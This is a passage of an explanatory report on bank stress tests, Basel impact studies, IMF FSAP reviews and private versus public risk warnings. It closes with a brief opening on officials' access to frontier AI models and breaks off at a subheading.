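Exaggerating works much less well for one bank acting alone. If a bank that accounts for 50 of the 943 exaggerates by 10 percent, the total rises by only 5, and the bank's eventual requirement falls by about 0.5 percent. Banks are more tempted to exaggerate if a rule affects only a few of them, or if they can agree through a trade association to read an unclear instruction in the most expensive way.

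QIS-4 suggests that banks do not always answer strategically. Large American banks mostly wanted Basel II, so they would have done better to report small, uniform reductions in required capital. They reported large reductions, which alarmed the regulators and delayed the rules. Their responses look more like hurried estimates made in a good year than an attempt to influence the outcome.

Supervisors can check the half of the spreadsheet that covers the existing rules against a bank's regular reports, where a false entry can be a crime. The half that covers the draft rules is much harder to check, because banks have not yet filed any reports under them. Supervisors can look for outliers, ask how a bank got its figure, or compare several banks' estimates for the same loan, as the American regulators did. These checks take effort, and nobody is required to make them. For QIS-4, the regulators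 did not check the original returns, and compared banks' estimates only after they became worried about the totals.

Voluntary participation can also make the sample unrepresentative. Germany and Italy supplied half of the 158 smaller banks (Group 2) that completed the 2010 study's second round, and the United States supplied none. The Group 2 average is therefore weak evidence about small American banks. Coverage of large banks was much better, and reached 100 percent in some countries. The EU made participation compulsory for a sample of its banks in 2021.

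The best check on an impact study is to compare its estimates with what banks report once the rule is in force. This is becoming possible in the EU, where banks began applying most of the final Basel III rules in 2025. The EBA has replaced its Basel III monitoring report with figures reported under the new rules, according to Retail Banker International. If the requirements turn out lower than the banks had estimated, that won't prove the banks exaggerated, because they have had since 2017 to move out of the business that the rules make expensive.

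## Publishing results bank by bank: stress tests

The Basel Committee publishes averages from its impact studies and keeps each bank's data secret. Supervisors who run stress tests use equally confidential data, but they often publish each bank's results by name. They rarely did so before 2009, partly because they feared starting bank runs. Some results published since then have calmed investors, while others have embarrassed the authorities within months.

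### From a scenario to a capital ratio

The supervisor first writes a scenario, a path for unemployment, house prices, interest rates and other variables over two or three years. The scenario is meant to be harsh but possible, not a forecast. The supervisor then needs to know what each bank owns. In the American test, banks with at least $100 billion in assets send the Federal Reserve records of individual loans. A mortgage record includes the balance, the borrower's credit score and the value of the home.

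A loss model combines the scenario with these records. Suppose a borrower owes $200,000 on a home worth $250,000. House prices fall 30 percent, so the home is worth $175,000. If the borrower defaults and selling the home costs $15,000, the bank recovers $160,000 and loses $40,000. If the model estimates a 10 percent chance of default, the expected loss is $4,000, or 2 percent of the loan. The table does the same calculation for a whole bank, with invented figures.

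| Type of loan | Amount | Loss rate in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Business loans | 40 | 8% | 3.2 |
| Commercial property | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Total | 110 | | 8.0 |

The bank starts with capital of 12 and risk-weighted assets of 100. Even in a recession, it earns 3 from interest and fees after expenses. With losses of 8, its capital falls to 12 + 3 − 8 = 7 and its capital ratio to 7 percent, still above the legal minimum of 4.5 percent. The income estimate matters as much as the losses, because without that income the ratio would fall to 4 percent and the bank would fail the test.

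In the United States, the result also determines how much capital the bank must hold. Since 2020 each large bank has had a stress capital buffer, equal to the fall in its ratio plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. The bank in the example loses 5 percentage points. If its dividends are 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, its buffer is 5.5 percent and its total requirement is 10 percent, before any surcharge for the largest banks. A small change in the loss model can therefore change how much the bank may pay its shareholders.

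The Federal Reserve uses its own models for stress tests. In the EU, banks do most of the calculations using a common method from the EBA, and supervisors then challenge their figures. The Federal Reserve and the EBA also publish different information.

| | Published in the US? | Published in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Yes | Yes |
| Each bank's projected losses and capital ratio | Yes | Yes |
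| Each bank's government bonds, by country | Not with the results | Yes |
| Loss models | Descriptions only until 2025, then the equations | The common method, but not the banks' own models |
| Records of individual loans | No | No |
| Supervisors' arguments with a bank about its figures | No | No |

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks were solvent, and Citigroup's shares briefly traded below $1. In February the Treasury announced a test of the 19 largest bank holding companies. Each bank estimated its own losses, using ranges of loss rates that supervisors supplied. More than 150 examiners, economists and other staff then compared the banks' estimates and adjusted those that looked too low.

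The harsher of two scenarios assumed that unemployment would average 10.3 percent in 2010. Under that scenario, the supervisors projected losses of about $600 billion over two years. The loan losses in that total came to 9.1 percent of all loans, a higher rate than American banks had suffered even in the Great Depression.

On May 7 the Federal Reserve published the results, including each bank's losses by type of loan. It told ten of the 19 banks to raise a total of $74.6 billion. Bank of America needed $33.9 billion, Wells Fargo $13.7 billion, the car lender GMAC $11.5 billion and Citigroup $5.5 billion. The banks had six months to raise the capital, and the Treasury promised to supply it if investors would not. By November nine of the ten had met their targets, mostly by issuing or converting shares and selling businesses. Only GMAC needed more money from the Treasury.

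The *Wall Street Journal* reported, however, that banks had bargained with the Federal Reserve before publication, and that Citigroup's capital shortfall had started at about $35 billion. The scenario also soon looked mild, because it assumed average unemployment of 8.9 percent in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3 percent. Even so, the GAO later found that the banks' losses that year were generally below the test's estimates.

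The test probably helped restore confidence, but it is hard to say how much. Bank shares had been rising since early March. That month the Federal Reserve greatly expanded its bond purchases, and in April accounting standard-setters relaxed the rules for valuing assets that were hard to sell.

### Irish banks pass in 2010

In July 2010 a committee of European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks. Seven failed, and they needed only €3.5 billion in total. Investors were worried that Greece might default, but the supervisors applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading. Banks planned to keep most of their bonds to maturity, and the test assumed that these would be repaid in full. If a bank had €1 billion of Greek bonds in its trading book and €9 billion outside it, and their price fell 23 percent, the bank would lose €230 million in the test, instead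 of the €2.3 billion fall in the value of all its Greek bonds.

The pass mark was a ratio of 6 percent. Allied Irish Banks passed with 6.5 percent and Bank of Ireland with 7.1 percent. Anglo Irish Bank, which had made some of the worst property loans, was not in the test. In September the Irish government sharply raised its estimate of Anglo's losses. Companies were already moving their deposits out of Irish banks, and in November Ireland had to accept an €85 billion rescue programme, including up to €35 billion for its banks. The state took over Allied Irish Banks in December.

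Ireland's central bank tried again in March 2011. It hired BlackRock, an American investment firm, to examine the banks' loans, and published the expected losses by type of loan. This time four banks needed €24 billion. Allied Irish Banks, which had passed the European test eight months earlier, needed €13.3 billion of that. The state could cover the gap because it had the rescue money, and the run on deposits eased over the following months.

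### Dexia passes in 2011

The new EBA ran the next European test. In July 2011 it published results for 90 banks. Eight failed, with a combined shortfall of €2.5 billion. The EBA used a stricter definition of capital and published more than 3,000 figures for each bank.

Dexia, a French-Belgian bank that lent heavily to local governments, had a ratio of 10.4 percent in the harsh scenario, more than twice the pass mark of 5 percent. It collapsed in October. The Belgian government bought its Belgian business for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to guarantee up to €90 billion of borrowing by the rest of the group.

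The test missed Dexia's main weakness because it measured capital, not access to cash. Dexia had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing, and its lenders stopped renewing that borrowing. Its capital was also weaker than the ratio suggested. Before the stress, Dexia had about €17 billion of core capital and €141 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12 percent. But its total assets were about €567 billion, far more than the risk-weighted figure, because lending to governments carried very low risk weights. A loss of 3 percent on its total assets would have wiped out its capital.

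The scenario also did not include a default by a euro-area government. Less than a week after the results, euro-area leaders agreed that private holders of Greek bonds should take losses. In December the EBA used market prices for government bonds and a target ratio of 9 percent, and found a shortfall of €115 billion. The July publication was still useful because analysts could apply their own loss assumptions to each bank's bond holdings.

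### Why the American test worked better

The European authorities disclosed far more figures from their stress tests in 2011 than the Americans had in 2009, but investors believed the European results less. The extra detail helped sceptics check the results, but it could not make up for a mild scenario.

The quality of the checks probably mattered too. In the early European tests, national supervisors were mainly responsible for checking their own countries' banks, and a bad result would have embarrassed them. In a 2017 study, Thomas Philippon, Pierre Pessarossi and Boubacar Camara used banks' losses in later European stress tests to estimate how sensitive each bank was to the economy, then compared the losses this implied under actual conditions with those the banks reported. They found that the tests were informative and unbiased on average, but saw some evidence that the tests understated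 risks in countries whose banking systems were already weak. Before its first test in 2014, the ECB spent about a year checking the loan files of 130 banks and cut the value of their assets by €48 billion.

Public money may have mattered most. A supervisor that reports a large capital gap with no way to fill it can cause a bank run, so it has a reason to choose a scenario that most banks will pass. The American supervisors could report a gap of $74.6 billion because the Treasury was ready to provide the money. In Europe each government had to support its own banks, and Ireland's could not afford to. The Irish test of March 2011 fits this explanation, but it also had a harsher scenario and outside checks. There have been too few tests to show how much each of these factors contributed.

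### What investors learned

Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino studied the 2009 test in *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014). They estimated how much each bank's share price moved around the main announcements, beyond what market-wide movements would explain. Investors had already largely worked out which banks would need capital, but not how much. Banks with larger capital gaps than expected had worse returns when the results came out. This suggests that investors would have learned little from a simple list of passes and failures.

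In *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017), Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied how investors responded to a series of Federal Reserve tests. They pointed out that the usual method, averaging price changes across banks, can hide what investors learned. If good news raises one bank's shares by 3 percent and bad news lowers another's by 3 percent, the average change is zero. They therefore also measured the size of each change regardless of its direction. By that measure, prices moved significantly more than usual when results came out, and investors traded more shares. The effect seemed greater for banks with more debt and more risk. The economists found no sign that the published results led analysts to do less research of their own.

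These studies show that the results gave investors new information, but not that the results were accurate, since investors would react even to a badly wrong result if it limited a bank's dividends. The Federal Reserve also publishes results for every bank it tests, so there is no similar group of tested banks with secret results for comparison.

### When disclosure does harm

Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner argue against full disclosure in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018). In their model, a bank needs a minimum amount of cash to survive. Its assets might turn out to be worth less than that, so it wants to sell them now at a known price. The regulator knows what each bank's assets are worth on average, but buyers don't, and in the simplest version neither do the banks.

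Suppose three banks each need to raise 8 by selling their assets, which in ordinary times are worth 12, 10 and 5. If the regulator publishes nothing, buyers will pay the average of 9 for any bank's assets, and all three banks are safe. If the regulator publishes the values, nobody will pay the third bank more than 5, so it loses the average price that had served as a form of insurance.

In a crisis the values fall to 10, 7 and 4, with an average of 7, so if the regulator published nothing, all three banks would fall short of the 8 they need. The regulator therefore has to publish something. Its best option is to pass the first two banks together and fail the third, because buyers will pay 8.5 for the assets of a bank that passes. The table shows how many banks can raise 8.

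| | Publish nothing | Publish each value | Pass the first two, fail the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times (12, 10, 5) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Crisis (10, 7, 4) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The argument explains why a regulator might publish grades instead of numbers, and why disclosure is more useful in a crisis. However, it relies on buyers accepting that a passing grade covers a bank worth 7, and on the regulator grading honestly. After the Irish banks passed in 2010, buyers had reason to doubt European grades. The argument also treats the banks' assets as given, but a bank that expects its results to be published may take fewer risks. In 2009 the Americans published detailed numbers during a crisis without ruining the weaker banks. This is consistent with the model, because the Treasury's promise gave those banks another way to get the money.

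### Should banks see the model?

A regulator can publish every bank's result and still keep its loss model secret. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Basil Williams explain why it might want to. Suppose office loans and corporate loans would both lose 8 percent in a recession, but the regulator's model wrongly predicts 6 percent for office loans and 10 percent for corporate loans. A bank with 50 of each shows the correct loss of 8. If the bank learns the model and moves everything into office loans, it shows a loss of 6, although it would still lose 8. If every bank does the same, the whole system depends on the office market.

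Secrecy can also lead a bank to refuse a sound loan that would benefit the economy, because the bank doesn't know how the regulator will treat it. The regulator can encourage lending by making the test easier, but then more of the risky banks will pass. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortages do little damage. Their model does not estimate how large these effects are for real banks.

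The closest historical case is discouraging for supporters of publication. A 1992 law required a stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that stood behind much of the American mortgage market. Their regulator published the full model in 2001 after years of public comment. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in a 2015 study that the regulator then left the model's estimates of mortgage defaults unchanged while the market changed. The companies kept passing the test until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. A regulator could avoid this by updating its model every year, but each update would need a new round of public comment.

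### The banks' lawsuit

On December 24, 2024, five business groups sued the Federal Reserve in Ohio. They included the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, and the American Bankers Association. They claimed that the stress tests violate the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to let the public comment on proposed rules, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, trades sue Federal Reserve over stress testing framework* (2025). In a passage quoted by The Spokesman-Review, the groups argued that the Federal Reserve set its capital buffer standards "in secret". Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* explains that the Federal Reserve had already promised reforms, but the groups faced a January deadline for suing and wanted to protect their position in case the reforms fell short.

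The court never ruled on that claim. The two sides agreed to pause the case in May 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks, Fed Seek to Pause Stress Test Lawsuit During Revamp* (2025), and in October they asked for more time. That month the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its models and to invite comment each year on its scenarios and important changes to the models. The Federal Reserve's staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (2025), lists what the Fed would disclose, including the models' equations, variables, coefficients and limitations, and the alternatives that staff had considered.

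The banks have a good argument about due process. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each percentage point on the buffer requires $10 billion of capital, and the bank could not see the calculation behind it. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, criticized the "limited transparency", unreasonable swings from year to year, and lack of a meaningful way to appeal, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Some results did need correcting. The Federal Reserve lowered Goldman Sachs's buffer in 2024, the first time it had granted a bank's request to do so, and it lowered Morgan Stanley's in 2025.

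Michael Barr, Bowman's predecessor, voted against the proposals. He expected them to produce "overly optimistic projections", partly because banks would game the test. He had warned in April 2025 that stress testing could become an "ossified exercise" that gave false comfort, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. When the Federal Reserve lowered Morgan Stanley's requirement, Barr said he looked forward to the Fed also raising requirements that were too low (American Banker's *Fed lowers Morgan Stanley's stress capital requirement*). Banks will point out a model that overstates their losses, but have no reason to mention one that understates them. Public comment is likely to have the same bias, because few people outside the banks have the knowledge or the motive to argue for higher loss estimates.

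Publication also helps banks more than anyone else, because a bank can run its own loans through the published equations and learn its result in advance, while outsiders lack the loan data. But secrecy may have protected less than Barr thought. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in a 2015 study that a bank's projected losses on each type of loan were closely related from one year to the next, so banks could already guess much of their result from the previous one.

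Publishing a draft scenario gives banks another way to game the test. If the Federal Reserve releases a scenario in October in which office prices fall sharply, and tests the loans that banks hold at the end of December, a bank has two months to sell its office loans. The October 2025 proposal would reduce this problem by testing the loans that banks held at the end of September. Banks could still adapt to features of the test that stay the same every year.

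### Where the dispute stands

The Federal Reserve adopted the reforms on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. The final rules are largely the same as the proposals, according to 鲍's article *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. From 2028 the Federal Reserve will also average each bank's last two results. If a bank's results imply a buffer of 3.5 percent one year and 5.5 percent the next, its buffer will be 4.5 percent. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks a year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

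Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, said the reforms would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules, made a more radical criticism. He wants the Federal Reserve to stop setting capital requirements from the test and instead use it flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

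Appel's suggestion would resolve much of the conflict. Banks can reasonably ask to know a formula that sets a legal requirement, while a search for hidden weaknesses works better if they can't prepare for it. The Federal Reserve already runs some extra scenarios that don't affect requirements, and publishes only their combined results. But if no requirement depended on the main test, supervisors would need another way to make banks hold enough capital for a recession, and banks would probably contest that too.

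The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported on December 5, 2026, in *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大*, that the trade groups had decided to withdraw their lawsuit. They said the Federal Reserve had greatly improved transparency. They still want changes to its model of income from sources other than interest, such as wealth management and investment banking, and the Federal Reserve is taking comments on that model. Because the case ended without a ruling, a future Federal Reserve board that wanted to make the models secret again would face the same legal question.

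Nobody can yet tell how much banks will game the new system, because the Federal Reserve will not calculate buffers from the revised models until 2027. Banks keep their existing buffers in the meantime. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this froze the buffers at "outdated levels" when newer results would reflect the banks' latest risks.

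### The latest results

*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the fall of 1.6 percentage points in the 2026 American test was the smallest since the Federal Reserve reformed the tests in 2020. In 2024 the fall was 2.8 points. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that projected loan losses rose, because banks had lent about 10 percent more over the year and parts of the scenario were harsher. Higher projected interest income more than made up for this, so the smaller fall does not mean that banks' loans had become safer.

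Part of that income came from the scenario. The yield on ten-year government bonds fell only to 2.3 percent in the 2026 scenario, compared with 1.0 percent in the 2025 one, so banks earned more on their loans. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* attributes the good result to this change rather than to better credit quality. That is mostly fair, but banks' actual earnings also rose in 2025, and the Federal Reserve's models carry those higher earnings into the projected recession. The two tests also covered different sets of banks, 22 in 2025 and 32 in 2026.

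Interest rates fell in both scenarios. Neither therefore tested banks against a sharp rise in rates, which is what damaged Silicon Valley Bank's bonds.

The EBA tests banks every two years and published its latest results in August 2025. The test covered 64 banks with about three-quarters of the EU's banking assets. In its scenario, the EU economy shrank by 6.3 percent over three years and the banks lost €547 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell by 3.7 percentage points, to about 12 percent. That is more than twice the American fall, but the scenarios, time periods and methods differ, so it doesn't show that European banks are riskier. The EBA no longer sets a pass mark. Supervisors instead use each bank's result to help set its Pillar 2 guidance, the extra capital they would like it to hold.

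For 2026 the ECB chose an exercise much harder to game. It asked each of 110 banks to start from a fall of at least 3 percentage points in its capital ratio and describe a geopolitical event that could cause it. The ECB planned to publish only overall conclusions, so banks could describe their weak points without investors reading about them.

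## IMF reviews and warnings given in private

Authorities that run stress tests already supervise the banks they test, but the IMF also assesses the supervisors and has to ask them for the data. Under its Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), a team examines a country's banks, supervision and readiness for a crisis, and the country's government then has a say in what is published. Twice a year the IMF and the FSB also brief ministers privately on unlikely disasters, and the ESRB can warn a government in confidence.

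### Who has to take part

The IMF and the World Bank launched the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. It was voluntary, and the United States had not yet gone through a review when its housing market collapsed in 2007. In 2010 the IMF's Executive Board made the stability part of the review compulsory for 25 jurisdictions with large or closely connected financial systems. The list has since grown to 47, according to the IMF's *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP*. Thirty-two of them must have a review every five years, according to the FSB's *Participation in the Financial Sector Assessment Program*, and the other 15 every ten years. Banks can change a lot between reviews, even on the five-year cycle. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, tripled in size in two years.

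Reviews under the IMF's Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) are compulsory for some countries and voluntary for others. In 2025 they included compulsory reviews of China, France and Switzerland, and voluntary ones of Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan. The IMF reviews advanced economies alone. In developing economies, the World Bank joins it and examines how well the financial system supports growth. The IMF typically does 12 to 14 reviews a year, which take up about 3 percent of its direct spending, according to its *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021).

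The review is compulsory for a country on the list, but the IMF's founding treaty lets the country withhold information about individual firms. The country can also ignore the recommendations, although later IMF teams must tell the Executive Board whether it followed them.

### Two weeks in the country

The review team sends questionnaires and asks for data on individual banks at least two months before its visit, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a set of answers to common questions. It wants the replies a month later. A mission chief and at least four or five colleagues then spend about two weeks meeting officials, bankers and investors. A country's first review usually takes two such visits.

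Authorities commonly give the team each bank's balance sheet and liquidity figures, and sometimes a sample of examination reports. Nobody outside the team sees the data, not even other IMF staff or the Executive Board. The team will sign a confidentiality agreement if the authorities ask. Its reports give only totals or replace bank names with labels such as "Bank A".

| Material | Who sees it | Who decides on publication |
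|---|---|---|
| Data on individual banks | The review team | The IMF may not publish it without consent |
| Aide-mémoire, with the detailed findings and advice | The country's authorities and the IMF | Neither side may publish it |
| Technical notes, for example on stress tests | The authorities and the IMF, then often the public | The country and the IMF |
| Financial System Stability Assessment, the main report | The Executive Board, then usually the public | The country, whose consent the IMF presumes |

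The authorities can comment on the aide-mémoire and the technical notes to correct mistakes. They do not see the main report until it goes to the Board, and IMF staff are not allowed to negotiate its wording with them.

### When the law keeps the data at home

The law bars some supervisors from giving the IMF a bank's file. In the United States, IMF staff have had to base stress tests on published accounts. In the EU, a 2019 amendment to the Capital Requirements Directive lets supervisors send the IMF aggregate or anonymised data, but IMF staff can read anything more detailed only on the supervisor's premises.

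Another solution is for the supervisor to run the test. The IMF team agrees a scenario and a method with the supervisor, whose staff do the calculations and return the results without the banks' names. Suppose they report that the banks' combined capital ratio would fall by 3 percentage points, while the IMF team's rougher estimate from published accounts is 4.5. The team can ask about the difference, and may learn that the supervisor knows of collateral that the accounts don't show, but it can't check this against the loan files. The supervisor also has a reason to be lenient with its own banks, as national supervisors had in the early European tests.

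### What a government can take out

The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) sets out two grounds for deleting a passage before publication, both limited to information that is not yet public. The first covers information that matters to markets in the near term and is specific enough to create a clear risk of a disruptive reaction. The second covers operational details of a planned policy, if revealing them early would seriously undermine the policy.

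If a report gives the date on which the government plans to close several insolvent banks, the government can have that sentence removed because publishing it could start a run. A sentence describing how ministers pressed the supervisor to be lenient with state-owned banks has to stay, since the rules forbid deleting a passage just because it is politically sensitive. The staff's own forecasts and opinions also normally stay.

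The Executive Board always gets the full text. The director of the IMF's strategy department decides most requests for deletions, and a government that disagrees can appeal to the IMF's management and then to the Board. If the deletions would damage the IMF's credibility, the managing director has to recommend against publishing the report at all.

The IMF needs a government's consent to publish its report, but normally treats silence as consent. A government that wants time to decide can have 14 days after the Board has considered the report, and then another 14. Some countries have opted out and must agree explicitly each time. Any government can refuse, but the IMF then posts a notice of the refusal on its website until the report comes out. Investors might well read the notice as bad news, so even a government that dislikes its report has a reason to allow publication.

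### Portugal's review in 2026

Outsiders can see only the last steps of a review. In Portugal, the IMF team tested banks' capital and access to cash, and studied the links between financial firms. The IMF's timetable implies that the Portuguese authorities received the data request at least two months before the team arrived, but the exchange was private.

The IMF's main report, *Portugal* (2026), is dated May 15 and was published on June 23. Staff judged the risks moderate and recommended monitoring the conflict in the Middle East. Lusa's *Portugal* (2026) reported that the Bank of Portugal welcomed the findings the day after publication and promised to take the recommendations into account in its future work. The technical note on the stress tests, also titled *Portugal* (2026), did not appear until July 27, so journalists who covered the report in June did not have the full description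 of the tests.

The aide-mémoire will stay secret, so outsiders cannot compare what the IMF told Portugal in private with what it published. That comparison would be the best test of whether publication makes IMF staff more cautious.

### Ireland's clean bill of health

The program's most embarrassing report is probably the one on Ireland from August 2006. Irish banks were lending heavily against property, and IMF staff mentioned growing household debt as a risk. But they called the outlook for the financial system positive and thought the big banks had enough capital to withstand a range of shocks. House prices then fell by about half, and the state put roughly €64 billion into the banks.

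Better access to data would probably not have changed the verdict, because the property boom was visible in published statistics. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Executive Board rather than to the managers whose work it evaluates, came to a similar view of the IMF's record before the crisis. It blamed groupthink, a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis, and a lack of incentives for staff to disagree.

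Shortly before the Irish report, the same office had reviewed the program itself and called it a "distinct improvement" in the IMF's ability to monitor financial systems, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Evaluation of IMF finance assessments* (2006). The program may have been an improvement, but an evaluator who checks whether reviews are thorough can easily miss a mistaken assumption that they share.

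The IMF later became willing to publish much worse news. In June 2012 it released an estimate that Spanish banks needed about €40 billion of capital, one day before Spain asked other European countries for help. Publishing the estimate is only modest evidence of candour, since investors had been worrying about those banks for months.

In 2019 the Independent Evaluation Office praised the reviews of the most important financial systems as high-quality and in-depth, but cautioned in its *Conclusions and Recommendations* that a major crisis had not yet tested the IMF's improvements.

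For the 2021 review of the program, IMF staff surveyed the officials whose countries they had assessed. The officials liked the clarity and candour of the advice and said they had carried out most of it. Where they hadn't, they mostly blamed politics. These answers are hard to interpret because officials are more likely to praise the candour of a report they find acceptable, and because they were judging their own response to the advice. The Executive Board's directors were less satisfied with the data and asked for further efforts to ease data constraints. The IMF planned to finish another review of the program by April 2027, according to its *Statement by the Managing Director on the FY 2027 Work Program* (2026).

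### The Early Warning Exercise

Country reviews can miss a danger that builds up in several countries at once. In November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed, the G20's leaders asked the IMF and the forerunner of the FSB to look jointly for such dangers. The two bodies held a trial run in spring 2009 and the first full exercise that October. The IMF's *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)* (2023) describes it as a twice-yearly assessment of tail risks, which are unlikely but would do great damage.

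The exercise is for unlikely dangers that would do great damage. Suppose one danger has a 30 percent chance of costing the world economy 0.5 percent of its output, and another has a 2 percent chance of costing it 10 percent. An ordinary forecast would discuss the first and might leave out the second because it is so unlikely, even though its expected cost is higher (0.2 percent of output, compared with 0.15 percent).

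According to the IMF (2010), the staff choose these risks by combining models and unusual databases with practical experience and judgement, and they aim to help prevent crises rather than predict when they will happen. IMF staff contribute their knowledge of economies, and FSB staff contribute theirs of financial regulation. The IMF's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2010) explains that for each risk they try to work out how officials could recognise that it was emerging, and which policies would then have to change. This is more useful than a probability alone, which neither body could estimate very accurately.

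The staff present the results in a closed session at the IMF's spring and autumn meetings, to a committee of about two dozen finance ministers and central bank governors who represent all member countries. The IMF has published its general method for choosing risks, but not the presentations, so an outsider can't look up which risks the staff chose in, say, October 2019, or how the committee reacted.

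Evaluators have had more access, and their verdicts are mixed. In 2019 the Independent Evaluation Office found that the exercise was widely considered a leading source of analysis. In 2014 it had recommended that the IMF consolidate and simplify its many ways of assessing risks, which at the time also included an Early Warning List and a Global Risk Assessment Matrix. *Strengthening the early warning exercise*, an article summarised by the Brookings Institution, argues that the exercise has not realised its full potential, partly because the IMF and the FSB have not made the most of working together.

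Ministers can think highly of the IMF's advice without acting on it. In *The IMF's policy advice needs a louder voice*, Mühleisen (2026) argues that the IMF already has the right tools but that its analysis carries too little weight in public debate. Mühleisen used to run the IMF's strategy department, so he knows the private channels well.

### Public and secret warnings in the EU

The ESRB decides case by case whether to publish a warning. Under its founding regulation, its General Board can issue a confidential warning by a simple majority of votes, but needs two-thirds of the votes cast to publish one. The board must also inform the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, early enough for the Council to react.

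The secret route is therefore easier, and it is unclear how often the board has used it. As a partial check, the board's chair discusses its work behind closed doors with a few senior members of the European Parliament at least twice a year.

In November 2016 the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published warnings to eight countries, including Sweden and the Netherlands, about house prices and household debt. In 2019 it sent six of them a formal recommendation, a stronger measure that requires the recipient to act or explain why it hasn't. Because the ESRB made its warnings public, anyone can see that it thought most of the eight had done too little. It is hard to say whether the countries would have done even less after a private letter.

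On September 22, 2022, the board adopted its first general warning, addressed to the whole EU financial system, and published it a week later as the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 22 September 2022* (2022). Energy prices and interest rates were rising quickly, and the board feared that a recession and falling asset prices would hit borrowers and banks together. The Riksbank's *ESRB warns about vulnerabilities in the EU financial system* (2022) summarises the warning as a call for the financial sector and its supervisors to preserve or strengthen resilience. That mostly meant keeping plenty of capital and setting money aside for bad loans.

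EUobserver's *EU officials were warned of risk over issuing financial warning* suggests that some people thought publishing the warning was risky. But the warning does not appear to have started a run on any bank. It named no bank, and investors already knew about the energy crisis.

The forecast turned out partly right. The day before publication, the Bank of England had to start buying government bonds because pension funds were selling them into a falling market. Britain had left the EU, but many of the funds involved were based in Ireland and Luxembourg. The EU avoided a deep recession and no large EU bank failed, perhaps because the warning made banks more careful, or because the winter was mild and gas prices fell. Outsiders can at least debate the cause, because they can read what the board said.

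### When to warn in private

Suppose a supervisor has left a weakness uncorrected, and there is a 20 percent chance that it will lead to a crisis costing 100. If the IMF warns the supervisor privately, the chance that the supervisor will fix the weakness is 50 percent. A public warning raises this to 80 percent because of the embarrassment, but it might start a panic and bring on the crisis immediately. The table shows the expected costs.

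| | Private warning | Public, 3% chance of panic | Public, 10% chance of panic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of panic | 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Cost of the weakness, if it goes uncorrected | 10.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Total | 10.0 | 6.9 | 13.6 |

With these numbers, the private warning is better if the chance of panic is above about 6 percent. The chance is probably higher than that for a warning that a named bank is short of cash, but not for a warning that houses are overpriced, because houses take a long time to sell. The choice also depends on who has to act. A central bank can privately make one bank raise capital, but thousands of lenders can't become more careful in response to a warning they haven't seen.

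The 50 percent figure is the worrying one, because a private warning works only if the recipient is able and willing to act, and secrecy makes it easier to do nothing. Landsbanki still expanded abroad after Iceland's ministers received the private warning in February 2008. The public learned of the warning only because parliament ordered an investigation after the banks failed.

The people who choose between a private and a public warning often have a stake in the choice. An official who warns in private avoids a row with the government concerned, and avoids public criticism if the warning turns out to be wrong. Publishing warnings, by contrast, tempts officials to warn about everything so that they can never be said to have missed a crisis.

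Secrecy also makes it almost impossible for outsiders to tell how well the staff estimate risks. If the staff warn of one unlikely danger and it doesn't happen, that proves nothing, because it probably wouldn't have happened anyway. Suppose that over the years they warned of 40 unrelated dangers and gave each a 5 percent chance. About two should have happened. If eight did, the staff were badly underestimating the risks. If none did, they may have been exaggerating, although there was a 13 percent chance of that result even if every estimate was right. Some dangers may also have been avoided because ministers acted in time, so an outsider would need to know what the ministers did as well as what the staff warned of.

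The IMF and the FSB could make such a check possible by publishing each presentation after, say, five years, when most of it would no longer move markets. Currently, only people who attend the presentations can compare the warnings with what happened later, and few finance ministers stay in office long enough to hear 40 warnings.

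## What governments and panels can see of frontier AI today

Bank supervisors can read a bank's files because legislatures gave them that power. The EU has given its officials a similar power over frontier developers, but they could not enforce it until August 2026. Elsewhere, officials mostly depend on developers' own summaries or on access that developers choose to grant. In April 2026, for example, financial authorities needed to know what a new AI model could do to banks, but most of them could not use the model.

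### What officials can demand

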